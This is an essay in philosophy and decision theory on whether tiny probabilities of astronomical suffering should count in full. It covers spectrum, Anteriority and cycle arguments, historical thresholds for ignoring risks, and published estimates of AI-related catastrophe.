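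Tiny probabilities can still be well supported when we understand the mechanism. For example, we can calculate that the chance of 66 fair coins all landing heads is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰. A commenter on the forum post *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* makes the same point with an election that affects N people, in which one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of being decisive. Voting seems about as worthwhile at any N, because the benefit grows as the probability shrinks and a well-understood model supplies both numbers. The commenter would reserve the word "Pascalian" for probabilities that are more or less made up. That seems to describe what is suspicious about many wagers, but fanaticism as Tarsney defines it applies to well-supported probabilities too, so someone who knew that a chance was exactly 10⁻²⁰ could still ask whether it should count in full.

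The expected suffering from the second hazard is also far more sensitive to errors in its probability. If we have underestimated both probabilities by one in a billion, the expected suffering from the first hazard rises by one part in a million, while the expected suffering from the second becomes a hundred billion times larger. Overestimates matter too. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that the case for the bargain depends on whether the mugger's chance of being honest is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁹. At the second figure, an offer that seemed worth 100 happy days is worth a tenth of a day, and Pascal has no reliable way to tell which probability is right.

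Admitting such errors does not always make remote risks less important, as Russell's dialogue shows. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he is facing. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses the higher figure, he overvalues the offer by a factor of two, and if he guesses the lower one, he undervalues it by a factor of about 5,000. If muggers always promise just enough to give a 50% profit by Pascal's guess, he should plan to refuse those who strike him as more honest and pay those who strike him as less honest. This plan seems bizarre, as Pascal himself says.

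The two hazards also differ in how much they depend on enormous stakes. Suppose we count no catastrophe as worse than 10¹⁵ years of suffering. The first hazard still carries an expected billion years of suffering, while the second carries only 10⁻⁵ years, or about five minutes. But taking the second hazard seriously doesn't by itself make someone a negative fanatic, because a fanatic follows the arithmetic however small the probability and however large the stakes. A person who set the limit at 10⁴⁰ years would count both hazards in full, but would give almost no weight to a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of anything.

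### Small probabilities and small differences in probability

So far the comparison has been between a certain harm and a remote catastrophe, but Tarsney points out that real choices rarely look like this. A voter's preferred candidate already has some middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Similarly, human extinction has a non-trivial probability, short of certainty, whether or not someone donates to prevent it, and the donation might reduce that probability very slightly.

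Tarsney illustrates the difference with gains, but the example works equally well for harms. In one case, accepting a year of suffering removes a two-in-a-billion chance of a billion years of suffering. In another, accepting a year of suffering lowers the chance of those billion years from 50.0000001% to 49.9999999%. In both cases, accepting one year avoids two expected years of suffering. In the second case every outcome is quite likely, and only the change in probability is tiny. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds expected value reasoning fanatical in the first case will have the same reaction to the second.

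We tend to describe both cases as a tiny chance of making a huge difference. Tarsney argues that we ultimately ought to care about how things turn out, not the difference we make, so "a tiny difference in probability" is the more accurate description. The chance of making a difference may not be tiny. If history is sensitive enough to small events, almost any action might have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one, leaving only a tiny net effect.

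Showing that astronomical suffering isn't so unlikely therefore doesn't fully defend work on s-risks. A donor who reduces a 10% risk by 10⁻¹² is still relying heavily on a very small change in probability. Tarsney argues that bounded utility functions and tail discounting, two standard ways to limit the influence of tiny probabilities, can leave people just as willing to pay for such small changes.

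### Three working tests

These distinctions suggest three tests of whether a worst-case priority depends on fanaticism. They are working tests, not an established doctrine. The first two correspond to Russell's division of fanaticism into the idea that some things are extremely valuable or terrible and the idea that even an absurdly small chance of them can justify a large sacrifice.

1. Set the remotest probabilities to zero. Does the priority survive?
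2. Cap the stakes, so that no catastrophe counts as worse than some fixed amount of suffering. Does it survive?
3. Refuse to let larger stakes make up for ever smaller probabilities. Does it survive?

Suppose a clinic is certain to prevent 10,000 years of severe suffering, while a research project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe involving 10³⁰ years of such suffering. The chance is now 10%, and the project would lower it by 10⁻¹². Without any adjustment, the project is far better because it prevents 10¹⁸ years in expectation. It also passes the first test if we apply the test to the probability of the catastrophe, since 10% is far above any plausible threshold. But if we apply the test to the change in probability and ignore anything below one in a billion, the project is worth nothing. It therefore makes sense to apply the test both ways and report both results.

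On the second test, a cap of 10¹⁵ years reduces the project's expected benefit to 1,000 years, so the clinic wins. A cap of 10¹⁷ years raises the expected benefit to 100,000 years, and the project wins again. The break-even cap of 10¹⁶ years is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows how much suffering one must be willing to count before the project comes out ahead. A project that could eliminate the 1 in 1,000 hazard described above would beat the clinic even with a cap of 10⁸ years.

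The third test is whether the case for the project weakens in proportion when the probability falls. If the stakes are fixed at what the evidence supports and the probability turns out to be a thousand times lower than expected, the case should become a thousand times weaker. If defenders respond by proposing a catastrophe a thousand times worse, and would do so again after the next reduction, they are relying on negative fanaticism's claim that for every probability there is a large enough catastrophe. Bostrom's mugger argues this way. Defenders can pass the test by naming in advance a probability at which they would stop prioritizing the project, whatever the stakes. They can also appeal to a worse scenario if they have independent evidence for it and didn't introduce it just to rescue the conclusion.

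A priority that passes all three tests over a reasonable range of thresholds and caps doesn't depend on fanaticism, even if some of its supporters are fanatics. If it fails, it might still be right, since fanaticism might be true, but its supporters then have to defend both their forecasts and the great weight they give to very remote possibilities.

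## Arguments for and against unlimited weight for tiny risks

Negative fanaticism has little intuitive appeal, but its defenders argue that it follows from principles most people already hold, and that rejecting it has worse consequences than accepting it. Philosophers usually state the arguments on both sides in terms of benefits, such as a tiny chance of a wonderful future, but each has a counterpart for harms.

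### Fifty thousand reasonable trades

The simplest argument for fanaticism is the spectrum argument, which moves from a certainty to a tiny chance in small steps. In the version by Beckstead and Thomas, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then a ticket for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. The person makes 50,000 exchanges and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

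We can reverse the story for harms. Suppose someone has a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and otherwise won't suffer at all. The devil offers to make the possible suffering ten times shorter if the person accepts a probability about 0.1% higher. This looks like an excellent deal, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 deals, a person who was almost certain to avoid suffering is certain to suffer for a year.

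The argument has two premises. The first is that making a harm slightly more likely is worthwhile if it also makes the harm sufficiently smaller. The second is transitivity, which implies that a chain of improvements always ends in something better than its starting point. If both are true, the certain year is better than the original risk. The same reasoning applies to any starting probability above zero and any certain harm at the end, so negative fanaticism follows.

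An opponent who accepts transitivity has to refuse at least one deal. Someone who thinks the badness of suffering levels off would refuse the first, since 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹ years would be practically as bad as 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would refuse the deal that takes the risk past that threshold. Either refusal looks odd in isolation, and it is hard to find a better place to stop. In similar arguments about the quality of experiences, an opponent might point to a natural break, such as between discomfort and agony, but there is no natural break between high and low probabilities.

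Beckstead and Thomas also support the first premise without relying on intuitions about slight changes in probability. Their example concerns saving lives, but it works for harms too. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 years of suffering, and we split that 10% into a main part of 9.9% and a remainder of 0.1%. Raising the suffering in the main part to 10,000 years while lowering it in the remainder to 999 would clearly make things worse. Going to 100,000 and 998 would be worse again. After 1,000 such changes, the main part has 10¹⁰⁰³ years and the remainder has none, so a 10% chance of 1,000 years is better than a 9.9% chance of 10¹⁰⁰³ years. Anyone who disagrees must say that, at some step, sparing one year in the less likely case outweighs a tenfold increase in a case 99 times as likely.

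### The same risk for every person

Tarsney finds a different argument for fanaticism more compelling. Its central premise, Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of each kind of life in both. Suppose we are comparing three options across four equally likely states of the world. Each number is how many equally miserable lives there are, and A to D are different groups of possible people.

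| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spread | 1,001 (group A) | 1,001 (group B) | 1,001 (group C) | 1,001 (group D) |
| Concentrated | 4,004 (all groups) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spread is worse than Certain because it leads to more miserable lives whatever happens. Under Concentrated, each member of the four groups has the same one-in-four chance of a miserable life as under Spread, so by Anteriority the two are equally bad. By transitivity, Concentrated is therefore worse than Certain. With a trillion states and a trillion groups, the same reasoning makes 1,000 miserable lives for certain better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of about 10¹⁵ miserable lives. We never multiply a probability by a value. To cover every possible certain harm, we also need a premise called Negative Additions: any outcome can be made worse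 than any other by adding enough miserable lives.

The natural objection is that Anteriority ignores how people's fates are correlated. One person might prefer Concentrated because it offers a 75% chance that nobody suffers, and another might prefer Spread because it rules out the largest catastrophe. Both preferences seem reasonable, but Anteriority allows neither.

Tarsney gives a case in which such patterns seem to matter. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two starships. Design 1 works only if one physical theory is true, Design 2 works only if a rival theory is true, and the theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while if the second is true, it probably contains no others. The choice of design doesn't affect anyone's chances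 of any particular life, so by Anteriority the designs are equally good. Yet it seems reasonable to prefer Design 2, because some civilisation would then very likely survive whichever theory is true.

Anteriority also leads to a contradiction when there are infinitely many states, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In one prospect, a first group of people has good lives in state 1 and bad lives in every later state. A second group does not exist in state 1, has lives in state 2 good enough to outweigh the first group's bad ones, and has bad lives in every later state. Further groups continue the pattern, so every state is better than it would be without the added people. A second prospect swaps the good and bad lives, again with numbers chosen so that each new group outweighs the earlier ones, and every state is worse than it would be without the added people. Each person has the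 same chances in both prospects, so Anteriority implies that the first prospect is no better than the second, even though it is sure to turn out better.

Tarsney concludes that comparing prospects person by person is a mistake. A defender can reply that Anteriority holds when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and that the argument for fanaticism requires only this finite case.

### Intuition and the Indus Valley

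Many people would reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Both findings concern harms, so our sense that we can ignore a remote catastrophe may partly reflect a habit of ignoring risks that plainly matter. The findings are weaker evidence about a risk of 10⁻²⁰, because the fact that it is a mistake to treat 1% as zero doesn't show that it is a mistake to treat 10⁻²⁰ as zero.

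Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Wilkinson adds that they must let distant events they can't affect influence their choices. This last argument, the Indology objection, concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. It holds that opponents of fanaticism can face two options, A and B, and judge A better while they are unsure how life went there, even though they know that, whatever they learned about it, they would conclude that A was not better.

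This does look irrational, but Wilkinson can't use the Indology objection to support fanaticism, because its premises contradict one another. The objection assumes that if A would not be better than B given any possible answer to some question, then A is not better now. Russell proves that this principle is incompatible with fanaticism, given only that we prefer whichever prospect is likelier to reach each level of value. The proof relies on a kind of gamble that is also used in the main argument against fanaticism.

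### A gamble worse than all its outcomes

Suppose the devil flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The victim suffers for two years if this takes one flip, four years if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds one year to the expected suffering (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected suffering is infinite even though each result is a finite period of suffering. This is the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century gambling puzzle, with suffering in place of money. Someone who minimises expected suffering and counts every year equally would accept any finite period of suffering to avoid the gamble, including any period the gamble could produce.

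Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism about benefits, even without expected value theory, implies that some gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. A parallel argument works for harms. Start with any harm x₀. By negative fanaticism, there is a harm x₁ so bad that x₀ for certain is better than a 1/2 chance of x₁. There is also a harm x₂ so bad that x₁ for certain is better than a 1/4 chance of x₂, and so on. Now suppose the devil flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and imposes xₙ if that happens on flip n. This gamble is at least as bad as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ with no harm otherwise, which is worse than xₙ₋₁ for certain. Since this holds for every n, the gamble is worse than each of its possible outcomes.

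Fanaticism has more extreme implications if suffering could be infinite. If a small chance of some finite catastrophe is worse than a given certain harm, the same chance of infinite suffering must be worse too. A negative fanatic would therefore accept any finite amount of certain suffering to avoid any chance of infinite suffering, a pattern Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity obsession". Few people could honestly put the chance of infinite suffering at exactly zero.

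Tarsney uses the St Petersburg gamble to build a money pump, a series of choices that leaves someone predictably worse off than they needed to be. The original example concerns benefits, but it could be adapted to harms. In this version, a negative fanatic, who counts every year of suffering equally, must face the gamble above with a green coin. First, the devil will flip a blue coin under the same rules and show the result. The fanatic can then keep the green gamble or serve the blue sentence plus one extra day. Whether the blue sentence is four years or a million, the fanatic will choose to serve it and the extra day, because the green gamble has infinite expected suffering.

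Before flipping either coin, the devil also offers to reduce the surcharge to half a day if the fanatic commits to the blue sentence now. The fanatic can foresee choosing the blue sentence anyway, so the fanatic accepts to save half a day. But the blue and green coins have the same odds, so rejecting both offers would have given the same chance of every sentence with no surcharge.

One reply is that the fanatic should decide at the start to keep the green gamble and then stick to that decision. Tarsney doubts that the fanatic should follow an earlier decision over a preference that is rational at the time of the choice.

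A better reply is that infinite cases may be special. Suppose the devil stops each coin after 100 flips and imposes 2¹⁰⁰ years if it has not landed tails by then. The expected suffering is then 101 years. The fanatic will accept a blue sentence of up to 64 years and keep the green gamble if the blue sentence is 128 years or more. These choices reduce expected suffering, and the devil can't exploit them. The trap works only if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Perhaps nobody can coordinate their choices across infinitely many possible futures, and failing to do so isn't irrational.

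The fanatic can therefore hold a consistent position by restricting Anteriority and similar principles to finite cases and drawing no conclusions from infinite ones. Russell worries that this restriction seems unmotivated. For example, the reasons to respect what we would conclude after learning more don't depend on how many things we might learn. If a principle fails in infinite cases, we have less reason to trust it in finite ones. This seems right, though it weakens the arguments for fanaticism more than it supports the view that fanaticism is false.

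### Barrett's defence of moderation

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) argues that we have no good reason to give up moderation, meaning the rejection of fanaticism. According to Barrett, some arguments for fanaticism count against only certain moderate theories, while others raise problems that fanatics also face. This makes the choice between moderate theories more important than the choice between moderation and fanaticism.

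Barrett is most attracted to what he calls "difference-making discounting", which ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. In the earlier example, a clinic is certain to prevent 10,000 years of severe suffering, while a research project would lower a 10% risk of a far larger catastrophe by 10⁻¹². A planner who ignores only the worst one in a million outcomes would still choose the project, but a difference-making discounter would choose the clinic.

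This matches the common reaction that a donor shouldn't give up a guaranteed benefit for something that will almost certainly achieve nothing. It also avoids a strange result of bounded value functions, which can favour saving 1,000 lives for certain over a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives if the world is already close to the upper limit of value, even though a 90% chance is not a long shot.

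### Trades that go round in a circle

This reaction leads to problems when we apply it to a series of choices. Tarsney uses the name General Anti-Fanaticism for the view that a large enough certain benefit always outweighs a small enough change in probability, whatever the starting point. In the version for harms, there is some certain worsening and some small probability such that we should always accept that much added risk of a catastrophe rather than the worsening, however bad the catastrophe is and however likely it already is.

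Tarsney's cycle argument is meant to show that no one can coherently hold this view. A case with four equally likely states illustrates the argument, although 25% is not a small risk. The numbers are units of suffering, and one unit is the certain worsening that the anti-fanatic wants to avoid.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After trade 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
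| After trade 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| After trade 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| After trade 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each trade removes one unit of suffering from every state and then adds five units to one of them. An anti-fanatic who regarded 25% as negligible would accept every trade and end up with five units of suffering for certain instead of four. If the threshold is one in a trillion, the example needs a trillion states, each starting with a trillion units of suffering, and a trillion trades, but the anti-fanatic still ends up with more suffering for certain.

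The argument relies on three assumptions besides General Anti-Fanaticism. No Worst Outcome is the claim that things could always be worse. Badness could still have a limit, since each extra unit could matter less than the last. Minimal Dominance is the claim that we should prefer a guaranteed better outcome to a guaranteed worse one. Acyclicity rules out preferring each option in a series to the one before it while also preferring the first to the last.

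An opponent could reject Minimal Dominance by claiming that beyond some point, such as a trillion miserable lives, further suffering makes no difference to what we should choose. Tarsney finds this implausible, and people who worry about astronomical suffering would presumably agree. Acyclicity is the easiest assumption to give up. Someone who ignores changes in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ needn't have any preference cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, and exploiting a cycle that long would take more than 30 million years at one trade per second. Tarsney still considers such cycles a serious problem, because the preferences are incoherent even if nobody has time to profit from them.

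Bounded value functions and tail discounting avoid the cycle because anyone who uses them will refuse one of the trades, which is why they can still favour giving something up for very small changes in probability. Difference-making discounting doesn't avoid the cycle, since it endorses every trade if we treat the current option as the status quo and consider each trade separately. Barrett accepts that moderates face some consistency problems but argues that fanatics face nearly identical ones. The problems are similar, but the devil's coins can trap a fanatic only if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas a finite table is enough to trap a general anti-fanatic.

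### Whether harms are different

Tarsney notes that the formal arguments work the same way for benefits and harms, but that many people find negative fanaticism less counterintuitive. Making sacrifices to avoid a remote chance of catastrophe can look cautious, while giving up a good life for a remote chance of paradise looks reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments weigh especially heavily against negative timidity. They are especially sceptical that the badness of suffering has a limit, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Barrett likewise thinks it less controversial that each additional suffering life is as bad as the last than that each additional happy life is as good as the last. Beckstead and Thomas also object that negative timidity makes people extremely risk-seeking about terrible outcomes, so they may accept vastly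 more expected suffering for a very slightly better chance of escaping it.

Suffering-focused views can weaken the case for fanaticism about benefits more than the case for fanaticism about harms. The argument from Anteriority for positive fanaticism assumes that we can make any outcome better than any other by adding enough happy lives. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering will reject this. Similarly, the cycle argument for benefits assumes that every outcome could be better, which an extreme negative utilitarian could deny by claiming that an empty world is the best possible one. These objections don't apply to harms, because more suffering is always possible. Strong negative utilitarians do avoid one problem with Anteriority, because the infinite case that makes it contradictory requires good lives to outweigh bad ones.

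Someone can even be fanatical about harms without being fanatical about benefits. Russell gives the utility function −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives, and negative values of n can stand for unhappy lives. However many happy lives we add, utility never rises above zero, but each additional unhappy life doubles the loss. Someone who maximised this utility would be more cautious than almost anyone, accepting ten unhappy lives for certain (a utility of −1,024) to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of fifty (an expected utility of about −1,127, including the small loss of 1 that the function assigns to zero lives).

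These differences make it harder to be timid about harms, but they don't remove the problems with being fanatical about them. A negative fanatic still has to explain how a gamble can be worse than all its possible outcomes.

### Constrained Permissivism

Even if fanaticism is irrational, anti-fanaticism follows only if we also assume Completeness, the premise that, given any two prospects, a rational person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Tarsney thinks rational people can leave some comparisons open, and Constrained Permissivism, the intermediate view Tarsney defended in 2026, allows this.

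A rational person may maximise the expected value of a bounded utility function, as long as worse outcomes always have lower utility. The bound can be almost anywhere. Each additional year of suffering might count equally until the total reached a number too large to write down, or further suffering might hardly matter after the first few million years. In the first case, the person would act like a fanatic in any situation they were likely to face.

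A rational person may also have no settled preference between a certain harm and a remote catastrophe, but their choices must still be consistent. In the table of trades, such a person could accept the first three trades but would then have to refuse the fourth. By accepting the first three, they would have chosen each option over the one before it. Since they prefer the starting point to the final row, they must also prefer what they have after the third trade to the final row, which is what the fourth would give them.

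Constrained Permissivism rules out both unrestricted fanaticism and General Anti-Fanaticism, but it is more permissive towards fanaticism. A person may rank any finite set of options exactly as expected value theory does, and must depart from it only for something like the St Petersburg gamble. But nobody may rank even the five options in the table as the general anti-fanatic would.

To hold this view, Tarsney has to reject Anteriority. He also concedes that the view may seem to permit too much, although uncertainty about suffering that no choice affects might narrow the range of reasonable choices in practice.

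## Thresholds for ignoring a risk, and how likely suffering risks are

One simple way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any possibility whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. Mathematicians proposed such thresholds three centuries ago. Whether a threshold would exclude suffering risks depends on how high it is, how likely those risks are, and whether it applies to the probability of the catastrophe or to the probability that one person can make a difference.

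### Proposed thresholds since 1714

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised the first version of the St Petersburg game, whose expected winnings are infinite although nobody would pay much to play. In a letter of February 1714, included in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he concluded that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however large the prize. For the same reason, he thought a ticket in a lottery with one or two huge prizes was worth less than its average payout.

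Bernoulli never found a satisfactory threshold. In 1728 he considered a coin-tossing version of the game that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and assumed that no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play. Such a person must regard winning 32 coins or more as impossible. The chance of that is 1/32, so any probability of 1/32 or less counts as zero, and the game is worth two coins. But if a probability of exactly 1/32 still counts, the game is worth two and a half. Bernoulli admitted that the limit was "impossible to determine", since there is hardly more reason to ignore a chance of 1/100 than a chance of 1/99.

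The French naturalist Buffon used mortality tables to set a threshold for ignoring risks. In a 1777 essay, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he put the odds that a 56-year-old man would survive the day at 10,189 to 1. Men of that age don't worry about dying that day, so Buffon concluded that no hope or fear with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should affect us. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, replied that people who are already ill do worry, and suggested a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

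Buffon also considered a more troubling objection, that someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend will write a note about it the same day in case of sudden death. He answered that the motive is honesty towards the friend, not fear of dying. But the note would be pointless if the chance of sudden death counted for nothing. People often take small risks more seriously when someone else would bear the harm, and nearly all the victims of a suffering risk would be someone other than the person weighing it.

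*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives the mathematician Condorcet's threshold for ignoring a risk as 1 in 144,768. This is the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, and Condorcet thought it would worry nobody. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer 2024) lists Condorcet and Émile Borel among the many authorities who treated highly probable events as practically certain. That principle alone doesn't specify how high the probability must be.

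Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014, arguing that a rational person may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but doesn't have to. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains his argument with a building plan that calls for a board 10.5 centimetres wide. A board two millimetres off may do just as well, and Smith thinks a theory of practical decisions should allow for similar errors. In 2019 Bradley Monton also defended ignoring small probabilities, and argued that the threshold is subjective within reason. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as having probability zero. That is about 200 billion times lower than Buffon's threshold.

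### Risks people already guard against

A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still use planes that can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures they will probably never experience. Astronomers track asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Few people think pilots or astronomers are falling for Pascal's mugging. One in a million is therefore a reasonable everyday benchmark, and a concern about a risk at least that likely isn't Pascalian just because the probability is low.

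The benchmark doesn't show how much we should give up to reduce such risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Putting on a seatbelt takes a few seconds, far less than the decades spent on a career in s-risk research.

Everyday precautions also guard against small risks that add up through repetition. On a rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did so once a day for 80 years, or about 29,000 times, would have about a one-in-five chance of being seriously injured. The habit of looking is therefore worthwhile, but a donor trying to prevent one particular catastrophe doesn't get 29,000 chances for the donation to help.

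### What the estimates say

Few people have published a numerical probability for suffering risks. In the 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel argued that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, but gave no figure. The main technologies involved would be superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, which people already have independent reasons to take seriously. He added that we judge probabilities partly by how easily we recall examples, so we tend to underestimate events without precedent. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction caused by AI but not about suffering risks.

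A sceptic could reply that many s-risks require digital minds that can suffer, whereas AI might kill everyone even if machines cannot. An anonymous respondent to the 2026 expert survey put the chance of AI systems capable of suffering at one in a million. That estimate covers only the precondition, so the probability of astronomical suffering in such systems would be lower still.

The Center for Reducing Suffering doesn't give a number either, and says that a precise calculation is impossible. Its case that the probability isn't negligible rests largely on the number of independent pathways. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, industrial animal farming could still expand on a cosmic scale, and so could oppressive political systems. To avoid an s-risk, we would have to avoid all of these outcomes. With n independent pathways, each of probability p, the chance that at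 least one leads to astronomical suffering is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten pathways with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each give a total of about 1%. But at 1 in a billion each, the total is only 1 in 100 million, and at 1 in a million each, it would take about 10,000 pathways to reach 1%. The pathways may also be less independent than they look. Farming or political oppression would probably have to spread far beyond Earth, or to digital minds, before the suffering became astronomical. If neither happens, most of the pathways are ruled out at once. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who already gives several pathways a modest probability than for someone who thinks each one is absurdly unlikely.

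That second person needs a very reliable argument, though. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that if we are only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can lower a probability by a factor of 100 at most. Suppose we would give a digital s-risk a probability of 1 in 1,000, and then someone offers a proof that machines can't suffer. If we are 99% confident in the proof, the probability should still be at least 1 in 100,000. This doesn't help Pascal's mugger, whose story is extremely improbable before anyone argues against it.

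Daniel's comparison is also only as informative as the estimates of extinction risk, which vary enormously. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century. In 2021, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

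Even the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of a risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public in 2023, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. A follow-up survey gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers we have just seen.

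| Event and source | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Everyday benchmark (1 in a million) | Monton (about 1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any suffering risk (Daniel, 2017) | No figure; "not much" below AI extinction | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI systems capable of suffering (one survey respondent, 2026) | 1 in a million | Ignore | Ignore | Borderline | Count |
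| Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years (Ord, 2020) | 1 in 10 | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, within 100 years (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) | At least 1 in 1,000 | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 (public, answering in percentages) | 2% | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 (public, answering "1 in X") | 1 in 30 million | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
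| Human extinction within five years (lowest answer from AI experts) | 1 in 100 billion | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Count |

Every figure in the table exceeds Monton's threshold. Whether the figures exceed the other three thresholds depends on whose estimate we use and how we phrase the question. If s-risks are a tenth as likely as an AI catastrophe, their probability is 1 in 100 on Ord's estimate and 1 in 10,000, exactly Buffon's threshold, on the conservative one.

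### The scenario, the field and the individual

Suppose a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a field of researchers and donors can reduce that probability by 1% of its value, or 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 people contribute equally, each reduces it by 1 in 100 million. The scenario's probability is above all four thresholds. The field's effect is below Buffon's threshold but above the other three, while the individual's effect is above only Monton's.

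We can also ask how likely the scenario would have to be for each of these probabilities to reach a given threshold:

| Threshold | Applied to the scenario | Applied to the field's effect | Applied to one person's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Impossible |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About 1 in 1,450 | 69% |
| Everyday benchmark | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
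| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 20 billion |

If we apply Buffon's threshold to individual effects, none of the 1,000 contributors should help even if the catastrophe would otherwise be certain, because each can lower its probability by only 1 in 100,000. That seems much too strict. Buffon was considering whether a man should worry about his own death, not how thousands of people should share the work of preventing a disaster.

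Real donations can have much smaller effects. On the figures Kosonen uses, $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, so $10,000 would lower it by about 1 in 10 billion. The same amount would lower extinction risk by 1 in 50 trillion if spent on preventing pandemics, and by 1 in 33,000 trillion if spent on detecting asteroids. The asteroid figure is below even Monton's threshold.

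### Low risks and small differences

Kosonen considers three ways that ignoring small probabilities might undermine the case for work on the long-term future. One of these, the "low risks" argument, is that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to count. Kosonen replies that the estimated risks are above any reasonable threshold for ignoring them, since Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6.

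Kosonen's second reply relies on tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. Even if near-term extinction were extremely improbable, it would not be in either tail, because better and worse futures are both likely enough to count. The future might be worse than extinction because of animal suffering, for example. This reply doesn't work for s-risks, because a future dominated by astronomical suffering is among the worst possible outcomes. Tail discounting would ignore such outcomes if their total probability were low enough. Defenders of s-risk work therefore have to rely on the first reply and the uncertain estimates behind it.

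The "small future" argument is that if we ignore unlikely developments such as space settlement and digital minds, we should expect too few future people for the far future to take priority. Kosonen calculates that even then, a donation to AI safety would add more lives in expectation than malaria nets would save, provided humanity's expected lifespan is at least 265 years. This calculation gives less support to prioritizing s-risks, because many of them require space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen also thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen, and this point applies to s-risks too.

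The "no difference" argument applies the threshold to an individual's effect. A case from Rethink Priorities shows why this is dangerous. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people could each pay to fire a missile that has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile works is about 63%. But if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires and the asteroid destroys all life.

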